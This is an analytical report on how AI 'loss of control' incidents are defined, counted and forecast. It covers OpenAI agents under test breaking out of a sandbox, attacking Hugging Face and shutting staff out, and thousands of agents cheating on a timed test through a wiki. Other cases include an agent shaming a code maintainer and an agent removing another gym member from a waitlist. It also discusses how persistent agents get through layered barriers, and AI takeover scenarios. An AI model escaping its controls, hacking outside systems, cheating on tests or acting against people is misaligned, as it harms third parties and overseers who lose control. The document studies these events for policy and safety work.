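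American aviation has a similar division. Airlines and other operators must notify investigators of a crash immediately, while pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA. If someone reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, and it did not lead to a crash, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty.

For AI agents, the duties might be divided as follows:

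- **Log** every known attempt to cross a boundary, and keep the records long enough to search them when a new kind of failure comes to light. Most of the Mythos training episodes would need nothing more.
- **Report** within days if an agent enters someone else's system without permission, if weights leave the developer's machines without permission, or if an agent defeats an important control. Nobody would have to be hurt.
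- **Stop** the agents if the operator has tried to shut them out and failed, or cannot establish what they are doing. The operator could restart them only after fixing the cause.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have logged the events of 26 May and probably reported those of 27 June. It would have had to stop testing in early July, when its agents took over an internal service and shut staff out. OpenAI actually resumed the tests within days, and the agents soon got back onto the internet. A duty to stop until it had fixed the cause might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Neither state's law includes such a duty, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to stop to a department that would probably not have known about the test.

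Under the bill, stopping a model can be a matter of degree. The department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

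The government's existing powers are much cruder. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Even with the duties divided, a company could still dispute whether it had failed to shut its agents out, or whether a control was important. But these disputes would be about particular events that investigators can check in the records. A mistake about one duty would also leave the others in place, so an operator that wrongly decided not to report an incident would still have the log.

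All of this requires an operator who keeps records and can stop the agents, which is a problem for open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It could cover a large company selling access to Kimi K3, but a person running a private copy at home would have no duty under the Act to log, report or stop anything.

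## How the definition changes incident counts and forecasts

Because the law requires so few reports, the best-known figures on loss of control come from what users choose to post online. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese portal Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with money from the British government's AI Security Institute.

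Stricter definitions give a much lower incident count for July. Only a handful of known cases involved an agent leaving a test and attacking real outside systems, and people kept at least one way of regaining control in all of them.

### How the Observatory finds its cases

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how a program collects posts on X that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. One AI model discards clearly irrelevant posts. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9 on how strongly they suggest "scheming" (covertly pursuing a goal that the AI's user or developer did not intend) or related behaviour. A single action against the user's wishes can count, even if the AI hid nothing.

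A post needs a score of 5 to count. At that level the evidence is clear, and scheming or something like it is a more plausible explanation than ordinary error. The behaviour may still be minor. The researchers then merge posts about the same event and remove cases from experiments. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this process reduced 3,391,950 posts to 698 incidents.

Of those, 516 scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have removed almost three quarters of the incidents, leaving 182, and a cut-off of 7 would have left only 30. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the two experts agreed with each other. But MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that AI models grading incidents tend to bunch their scores in a narrow band. When most cases score exactly at the threshold, a small change in the scores or the cut-off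 can change the count substantially.

Excluding experiments matters even more. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one of the Observatory's recent cases, in which an Australian gym member's agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a class to get its user a place. That case counts, but the break-in at Hugging Face should not count under the published rule because it happened during a test. The few sandbox escapes of July are therefore mostly separate from the 306 cases, rather than the worst of them.

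Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their cases "scheming-related incidents". They reserve catastrophic loss of control for something close to the 2026 Safety Report's definition, and they found no cases of it. The Observatory now calls cases that meet the scheming criterion "loss-of-control incidents", which makes the same evidence sound much more serious.

### One month, several totals

The stricter count depends on the dates it covers and on what it treats as one incident. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July. Two independent testers also found that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to compromise outside systems that month, sometimes successfully, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the testers, the AI Security Institute, listed 19 separate actions by two models. That makes three incidents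 if each set of tests counts as one, or more than 20 if each action does.

Anthropic's first three intrusions are harder to date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported them on 31 July, but OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates them between April and July. July's count therefore rises by three if incidents are dated by announcement, but by perhaps one if they are dated by when they happened.

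| What has to have happened | Known cases in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI in ordinary use appeared to scheme or do something related, and someone posted evidence on X | 306 |
| An agent under test acted against outside systems without permission | Three sets of tests, perhaps four |
| An agent broke through a working barrier to reach them | One clear case, at OpenAI |
| People had no way left to regain control | None |

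Other collections use different units again. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents in the news, and its *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's 300-odd July cases into a single entry. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of every kind, added 148 incidents from May to July. This database and the Observatory collect incidents from different places, so comparing their figures doesn't show that AI disobeys its users more often than it causes harm.

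Incident totals also depend on which companies publish their findings. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, most or all of them from before July. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference is better evidence that Anthropic is more open about incidents than that its models misbehave more. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting, so the list can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

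Even people applying the same scale can rate the same incident differently. In early August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its five warning levels, although OpenAI's agents had done things that fit the description of Level 4. OpenAI published its technical report about three weeks after that assessment, so a later one might well be higher.

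The zero in the last row is only weakly reassuring. Verma argues that people cannot control what they cannot see, and an AI that had escaped might be one that nobody had noticed. Even with perfect detection, a record of no incidents would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of an irrecoverable loss of control were a dangerously high 5% a month, there would still be about a 54% chance of a year passing without one (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

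### What a doubling can mean

July's increase looks less dramatic when compared with the spring. The Observatory logged 306 cases in July, or about 9.9 a day, roughly the same as the 10.0 a day that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found between 9 February and 12 March. The count doubled from June to July mainly because June was quiet. The record that made headlines was for the 30 days to 7 August, when the Observatory logged 338 cases, or 11.3 a day. That is about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day, in March.

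It is hard to believe that AI models became twice as well behaved by June and then relapsed. The number of posts depends on at least three things:

reported cases = agent runs × share that go wrong × share of those that someone notices and posts

Reports rose by 94% in July. If people used agents 40% more and were 40% more likely to post about a failure, reports would rise by 96% (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) with no change in the models.

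The timing doesn't show whether misbehaviour increased or users just reported more of it. The two overlapping totals imply that the first week of August had 32 more cases than the first eight days of July. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident between those two periods, which probably made users more alert to misbehaviour and more inclined to post about it. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and a new model can fail in new ways.

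The evidence for a real increase is stronger for the winter. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of the study, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growing interest in the subject can't easily explain why incidents rose so much faster than posts. Wider use of agents could explain it, since several popular ones came out during those months, or users could have learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models became more inclined to misbehave, because they do not know how many conversations went well.

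Relying on posts on X also misses many cases. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, who use agents heavily and can recognise a strange command. A nurse or an accountant might not notice one, or their employer might forbid them to post about it. The true number is almost certainly higher, and the trend in reported cases can also be misleading if the share that people report keeps changing.

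### Tens of thousands of episodes

The largest figure came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were investigating tens of thousands of "security incidents", according to an Axios report of 26 September relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh describes these as episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly, and says outside researchers were also examining them. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

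These were cases under investigation, so the figure is more comparable to the Observatory's 183,420 posts that passed the first filter than to its 698 incidents. Companies also run so many agents that even rare behaviour can produce a large number of cases. At the rate at which early Mythos versions tried to get round network restrictions, 100 million training episodes would produce 50,000 cases. The number of cases is therefore poor evidence of whether the investigation will uncover something much worse than the public knows about.

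One event can also involve many agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for websites where AI agents had gathered. Reuters had reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. This could count as one incident, because the agents shared a developer and a purpose, or as thousands, because each agent broke the rules. Counting it as one is better for measuring how often a company's precautions fail, but each agent's decision matters when measuring how often agents cheat.

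### "Rogue AI is already here"

In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, the AI researcher David Krueger published an article titled "Rogue AI is already here". Whether that was true depends on what "rogue" means. If a rogue AI is one that acts against the wishes of the person using it, the Observatory had already found hundreds of examples. In its highest-scoring case, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this.

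The broad use has some merit, because people can still study and correct such behaviour easily while the agents are weak, and a word reserved for AI that nobody can stop would come into use too late.

Critics can fairly reply that "rogue" suggests an AI with its own agenda, which few of these cases show. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves write that the more severe harms in their data, such as deleted databases, may be better explained by agents misunderstanding what people wanted. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport says the system behind the July break-in "tried to ace a cybersecurity test". The word can also draw attention away from the company that ran the agents, as Gebru complained about the July case. The broad sense is useful as a warning about behaviour but not as a measure of danger, because it puts the matplotlib agent in the same category as an AI that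 has seized a power grid.

### Two statements about takeover

In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was forecasting a single event that has never happened, so monthly incident totals cannot confirm or refute his forecast. If incidents fell by half next year because companies trained their agents to stop deleting files, the risk of takeover might be unchanged, or might even have risen if the agents had merely become better at hiding what they did. Christiano said he worries that training teaches models reward hacking.

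Two people who both call the risk of takeover "high" may disagree widely about how likely it is. One might mean 10%, which they consider high given the stakes, and the other might mean 60%.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July incident for METR, reportedly described it as more than halfway to takeover. Being more than halfway there is compatible with almost any chance of takeover, so her description does not imply a probability above 50%.

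The time remaining at the halfway point also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose that takeover required 1,000 units of some ability, and that AI's ability doubled every six months. Measured in units, halfway would be 500, which is one doubling, or six months, from the end. If we count doublings from 1 unit, halfway would be about 32 units, which is five doublings, or two and a half years, from the end. If "halfway" meant completing half the steps in a scenario, such as leaving the sandbox, taking over machines and resisting shutdown, it would not imply a date, because the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones already taken.

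### How a resolution rule decides a forecast

Forecasting sites try to avoid this vagueness by giving each question a resolution rule that defines when the answer is yes. The rule can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI.

A forecasting site might have asked last winter whether an AI model under test would break into a real company's systems in the first half of 2026. One of Anthropic's models did so in January, and Google's Gemini did so in May. But Anthropic did not discover its January case until August, and the public learned of Google's later still. If the site had settled the question from public reports on 1 July, it would probably have answered no, but by the end of the year it would have answered yes. A well-informed forecaster should therefore have given different probabilities for the same event, depending on when the site planned to check.

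If a rule requires public confirmation, the forecaster has to multiply the chance that the event happens by the chance that, if it does, someone discovers and reports it before the deadline. If those chances are 60% and 50%, the right forecast is 30%. A reader who takes the 30% as the chance of the event itself will underestimate that chance by half.

The definition matters even more when forecasting whether AI will "replicate autonomously" by the end of 2027. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts could give probabilities of 100% and 2% because they define the term differently. If a laboratory demonstration counts, the answer is already yes, because open-weight models have copied themselves onto new machines in tests. If the model must do it unprompted and outside a test, there is no publicly known case. If the copies must also survive for a month while people try to remove them, the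 probability is lower still, because each added condition can only exclude cases.

### What a usable figure has to state

A reader can interpret a count or a forecast of lost control only if it comes with most of the following:

- the event, in terms an outsider could check, such as running a command on another organisation's machine without permission
- the unit, which may be an agent, a run, an action or a victim
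- whether tests count, or only ordinary use
- when the event happened and when someone discovered it
- who was looking, and in which records
- how many runs there were in which it could have happened
- whether anyone could stop the agent, and how long that took

A forecast also needs a deadline, a probability and a named source that will settle the answer.

Anthropic's first search of its records comes closer than most to a proper incident rate. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000. The units don't quite match, though, because one incident took place across four runs. The rate also can't be applied to Claude's ordinary customers, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

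## Comparing an escaped AI with past catastrophes

An incident rate measures how often agents break into real systems, but the people most worried about AI fear an event that might happen only once. Many of them believe that if an AI gained real freedom, the result would be worse than any past disaster, including the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War, which each killed tens of millions of people.

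The claim assumes that people cannot stop the AI, that it is capable enough to do mass harm, and that it acts against human interests. A sandbox escape establishes none of these. The developer can usually still stop the agent. Getting out may take little ability, as when Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. And the agent may have got out only to pass a test.

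Even the strongest sense of freedom, in which nobody can stop the AI and it pursues its own goals, guarantees only the first premise. A free AI could still be weak, and its goals could be harmless. For example, an AI that worked only on chess problems, on a few servers that nobody could find, would be free but hardly matter.

The premises support one another to some extent. If a government has tried hard to remove an AI and failed, the AI is probably very capable. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable AI would be dangerous whatever its goal. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that exists to make paper clips. Such an AI would make more of them if nobody could switch it off, and an AI with almost any other goal would also be better able to achieve it. But Bales's point about small,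 short-term goals still applies, so the third premise needs its own evidence.

### Leaks and epidemics

Past accidents show how much depends on whether the thing that got out could spread by itself.

| Event | What got out | Did it sustain itself? | Could people contain it? | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A little radioactive material | No | Yes; nearly all of it stayed in the plant | No detectable health effects |
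| Chernobyl, 1986 | A large part of a reactor's radioactive contents | No; the major releases lasted ten days | Partly, by evacuation and a shelter over the reactor | Fewer than 50 deaths directly attributed by mid-2005; predictions from 4,000 to about 40,000 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax spores | No | It ended without spreading from person to person | 66 deaths officially; other accounts give about 105 or up to 1,000 |
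| Influenza, 1977 | A virus, probably from a laboratory or vaccine trial | Yes | No | Estimates vary widely |
| Morris worm, 1988 | A self-copying program | Yes | Yes, within days | Perhaps 6,000 computers; $100,000 to $10 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A self-copying program that destroyed data | Yes | Yes, after it had done most of its damage | About $10 billion |

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, cooling water escaped as steam, and no gauge showed how much remained around the reactor core. The staff then cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. They had lost control of the reactor, but the two million people around the plant received an average radiation dose of about one sixth of that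 from a chest X-ray.

WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports that fallout from the reactor contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, and that governments eventually moved some 350,000 people out of the affected areas. But the amount of radioactive material could only decline after the release. Radioactive iodine halves about every eight days, so only about a thousandth of it was left after 80 days. Caesium and strontium take about 30 years to halve and will remain a concern for decades.

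Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll differ mainly in whom they count. The WHO figure of up to 4,000 eventual deaths covers the 600,000 most exposed people. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) gives about 9,000 when it includes all of the roughly six million people in the contaminated areas. For 570 million people across Europe, it predicts about 16,000 deaths, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.

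The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath* reports a higher estimate, based on a collective dose (the number of people multiplied by their average dose) of 400,000 person-sieverts and a 10% risk of fatal cancer per person-sievert. Cardis and colleagues use averages that imply about 285,000 person-sieverts and a risk of roughly 6%. Both estimates assume that even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk, which is controversial. Counting deaths is unlikely to settle the matter, because the 16,000 deaths would be only about 0.01% of Europe's cancer deaths.

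In 1979, somebody at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over the neighbourhood. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) calls the result one of the largest known human anthrax outbreaks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most patients lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. The death toll is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

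Anthrax is far deadlier than ordinary influenza, but *Anthrax revisited* notes that it does not spread from person to person. The outbreak could therefore infect only people who had been exposed to the spores.

The influenza virus that appeared in northern China in May 1977 was mild by comparison, but it spread around the world. It was an H1N1 strain, a type that had stopped circulating in people in 1957, and its genes were almost identical to those of samples from 1950. A virus that had circulated for 27 years would have changed much more, so somebody had probably kept it in storage.

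How the virus got out is less certain. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial most likely. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, also consider deliberate release as a weapon and conclude that the existing evidence cannot settle the question. According to Dhawan and colleagues, young people mostly had mild infections, and the excess deaths were largely among older people.

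An epidemic differs from a leak because it spreads itself, and a small change in the rate of spread can matter more than the size of the original release. Sverdlovsk had 96 officially recorded cases. If each case had led to an average of 0.5 more, the outbreak would have died out after reaching about 192 people. If each had led to 1.5 more, the tenth round of infections alone would have had about 5,500 cases (96 × 1.5¹⁰).

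Something that can copy itself may also leave its owner's control without starting to spread. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2 by mistake, a type of influenza that had not circulated in people since 1968. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes how health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples. The virus was still in test kits, and the authorities knew who had them. Stolen model weights on an unused disk are in a similar position, except that there may be no list of who has copies.

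Computer worms spread much as germs do, and their makers can lose control of them. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm in November 1988. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, to get past a possible defence. Copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. A friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping the worm, but few people saw them in time because the network was so disrupted.

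The NotPetya malware began spreading in June 2017 through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, but the malware also hit Russian companies. It probably spread further than its makers intended, even though it had no goals of its own.

July's break-in at Hugging Face was more like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak than the 1977 influenza. OpenAI's agents harmed what they reached, but the attack depended on a source that OpenAI could shut off. An AI that could replicate autonomously would be more like an epidemic. But something can be impossible to contain without being exceptionally deadly. Descendants of the 1977 virus circulated for about three decades, and most people who caught them recovered.

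### Separating incidents from accidents

*The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes seven levels of nuclear events, with events at each level about ten times as severe as those at the level below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Events with no significance for safety are called "deviations" and are placed at Level 0.

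| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deviation | No safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | A plant exceeds its operating limits |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a fault degraded the emergency power supply |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire knocked out safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: workers received fatal doses |
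| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957: a waste tank exploded |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Officials rate a nuclear event by its harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failures of safety measures that should have prevented an accident. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because its core was severely damaged, although very little radioactive material got out. An event that exposes a failure of safety measures but causes no damage can be rated no higher than Level 3. A near miss can therefore be rated as serious, but well below Chernobyl.

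On a similar scale for AI, the July break-in would probably count as an incident. Level 2 of the nuclear scale includes significant failures of safety provisions without actual consequences, and Level 3 includes near accidents with no safety provisions left. OpenAI's agents got past several safeguards and stole data, a real consequence, but nobody was hurt and the company could still shut them down. If agents had caused deaths, the event would count as an accident, even if their operator had regained control within minutes.

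The nuclear scale also rates thefts, putting that of a highly radioactive source at Level 3 and that of a moisture gauge, which contains a weak source, at Level 1, whether or not anyone is hurt. An AI scale could likewise rate the theft of a model's weights by what the model can do.

But the nuclear scale is not meant for security events, such as a deliberate attempt to expose people to radiation. Engineers can usually tell an attack from a safety failure, in which equipment breaks or staff make a mistake. The July event was both, because OpenAI's test equipment failed and the system inside it attacked another company. The agency also warns against using the scale to compare the safety of countries or companies, because serious events are few and countries differ in how they report minor ones.

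### What other industries mean by losing control

Stix and colleagues surveyed other industries and found that even one industry may use "loss of control" for different events. The nuclear industry uses it for both a runaway chain reaction like Chernobyl's and a missing radioactive source. In aviation and space, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone, or that a space station has become uncontrollable after hitting debris. Military documents use it for an enemy taking over a weapon, for stolen information and for interference with the chain of command. In the drug industry, it can refer to an infection that spreads uncontrollably.

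These meanings correspond to different AI events. OpenAI's agents left their intended path in July, so OpenAI lost control in the first of the aviation senses. It probably did not lose control in the drone sense, because it could still have stopped the agents. A developer whose weights have gone missing is more like the owner of a lost radioactive source, which may be harmless while it stays in its container. If a thief runs the weights, the model resembles a captured weapon, which may work perfectly for its new owner.

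Aviation also gives a good reason not to reserve the term "loss of control" for disasters. A pilot whose aircraft stalls at a safe height may lose control, recover, and land safely. Investigators still want to know about it, because the same failure nearer the ground could kill everyone on board. A pilot would find it odd that Apollo's scale classifies a similarly brief AI failure that does little harm as only a Deviation.

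### The comparisons people made in July

The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recalled that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether the break-in was that event.

The comparison with Three Mile Island is half right about what went wrong. In both cases, the operators were mistaken about the state of their own system. The plant's staff thought a valve was closed, and OpenAI thought its agents were offline. But nearly all the damage at Three Mile Island was inside the plant, while OpenAI's agents did much of their harm at another company.

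The comparison was mainly about politics, though, and the political response to Three Mile Island is hard to match. The changes the NRC lists after the accident include new rules on plant design and operator training, a duty to notify the regulator immediately of significant events, emergency drills several times a year, and at least two government inspectors working full time at each plant. The regulator had already authorised resident inspectors in 1977, so the accident partly sped up an existing change. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic this October are there because the company agreed to have them. The July incident will be politically comparable only if it leads to duties that companies cannot decline.

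Reforms in one country also may not protect another. The United States began tightening its rules after Three Mile Island, and seven years later a Soviet reactor of a different design exploded at Chernobyl.

"Warning shot" was the more popular phrase. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British government's AI Security Institute, called the incident "a clear warning shot" about AI systems that choose actions their users do not want. Hobbhahn called it a wake-up call. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took it as a warning "to not make them smarter" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

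It is fair to call the July incident a warning shot if the phrase means a fairly harmless event that is evidence of a worse one to come, although a literal warning shot is deliberate and nobody planned this incident as a warning. The incident was good evidence that agents can get through barriers their developers trust and that a developer may not notice for days, but it was not evidence that agents would resist being shut down. Soares's conclusion therefore needs a further argument about what smarter models would do. Sridhar Iyer of the networking company Versa drew a more modest conclusion, telling Kahn and Forlini that security controls must sit outside the model and work whatever its instructions are.

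John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical. He told ABC News that people have carried out cyberattacks since the internet began, and that the abilities that help a model attack also help it defend. He also pointed out that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors hear that a model is dangerous and take it to be powerful. His point about fundraising is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's wording but a weaker reason to doubt that the break-in happened, because Hugging Face had announced it before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

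Pueyo's "dress rehearsal" is the strongest of the three comparisons, because it implies a set sequence of events. In the sequence Pueyo attributes to pessimists, an AI escapes onto the internet, becomes uncontrollable, and then neutralises or kills humanity. Pueyo argues that the first step has now happened, which makes the later ones more likely.

How much more likely depends on what other people expected. Suppose someone gave the pessimists' theory a 10% chance of being right, and that the theory made an event like July's 90% likely. If the event was only 10% likely on any other view, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the theory's chance to 50%:

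0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

But if the event was already 60% likely on other views, the chance rises only to about 14%. This second case seems closer to the truth. People who expected no catastrophe could also have predicted a break-in, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack and removed the usual safeguards, and security experts already knew that sandboxes leak.

If an AI resisted shutdown, or its copies survived a determined clean-up, that would be much better evidence for the script, because fewer rival views predict these outcomes. Pueyo also mentions obstacles the script leaves out, such as the computing power and electricity an AI would need. Pueyo's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone had probably fallen by the end of that week or so, because people finally seemed to be reacting.

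### Worst cases and recorded tolls

One objection to claims that a free AI would be worse than Chernobyl is that they compare an imagined worst case with a recorded toll. Almost any technology, including nuclear power, looks terrifying when judged that way. Before 2005, well-publicised speculation put Chernobyl's eventual toll in the tens of thousands. Michael Repacholi, who managed WHO's radiation programme, said that the health effects were "potentially horrific" but turned out much smaller than first feared.

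It would be fairer to compare worst cases with each other, such as a hostile AI with a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If we compare actual deaths instead, known sandbox escapes have caused none.

The usual reply is that expected harm, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, can depend mostly on rare outcomes. Laboratory leaks are an example. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported since 1901, 29 of which killed someone. The official death toll at Sverdlovsk was 66. A 1995 outbreak of a mosquito-borne brain infection in Venezuela and Colombia, which many investigators trace to a laboratory, killed about 300 people and infected at least 100,000. If the 1977 influenza also came from a leak, it reached far more people than either. Someone in 1976 who judged the danger by the tolls recorded until then would not have expected a leak to start a pandemic. Harmless leaks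 are easier to miss or hide, so serious ones are probably a smaller share of all leaks than of reported ones.

We can use the three premises to estimate a rough probability for AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI becomes unstoppable, a 10% chance that such an AI could kill everyone, and a 1% chance that an AI with both properties would kill everyone. The chance of all three is one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800,000, which is 50 times the 16,000 that Cardis and colleagues predict for Chernobyl.

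The arithmetic is correct, but the probabilities are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure them. If each were half as large, the expected toll would fall to 100,000 people, and if the overall chance were one in a billion, the toll would be eight. The second and third probabilities must also be conditional on the earlier steps. An AI that had held out against governments would probably be more capable than a typical AI, so multiplying separate guesses about AI in general would give the wrong answer.

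The reply therefore justifies taking a small risk of extinction seriously, but it does not show that the risk is large enough to outweigh others. The same reply applies to nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, whose rare outcomes are much worse than anything on record. Even if all three premises hold, the harm might be much smaller than in 1918. An AI that killed a million people would satisfy them without causing the worst disaster in history.

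### Reactors and germs do not plan

The historical cases have a more basic limitation because nothing that escaped in them was trying to escape. A reactor does not search its building for weak points. Viruses adapt, but through random changes that sometimes happen to help them spread, and they cannot read a health ministry's plans and prepare for them. AI agents can do something close to that, as the Toronto program did when it read newly published security warnings to find ways into machines.

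Several barriers give less protection against an agent that can keep trying than against failures in equipment such as pipes and valves. For equipment, it is reasonable to reason that if three barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if an agent has a 1% chance of getting through a barrier on each attempt, and can make 500 attempts at each one, it has about a 99% chance of getting through any one barrier (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and a 98% chance of getting through all three. The barriers are useful mainly because they give people time to notice the attempts, so an unmonitored barrier adds very little.

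Burglars, spies and the makers of NotPetya are a better comparison in this respect than reactors or germs, because they plan. Security engineers already assume that an opponent will study their defences. The comparison with people is also more hopeful in some ways. Unlike a virus, an agent may obey an order to stop, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack in July. An AI that can plan might also conclude that it would gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them.

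An AI's ability to plan also makes it harder to know when the danger is over. In Sverdlovsk, some people fell ill up to 43 days after the leak, but a long enough period without new cases was good evidence that the outbreak had ended. An escaped AI might stay inactive until people stopped looking for it, so no fixed waiting period would give the same assurance.
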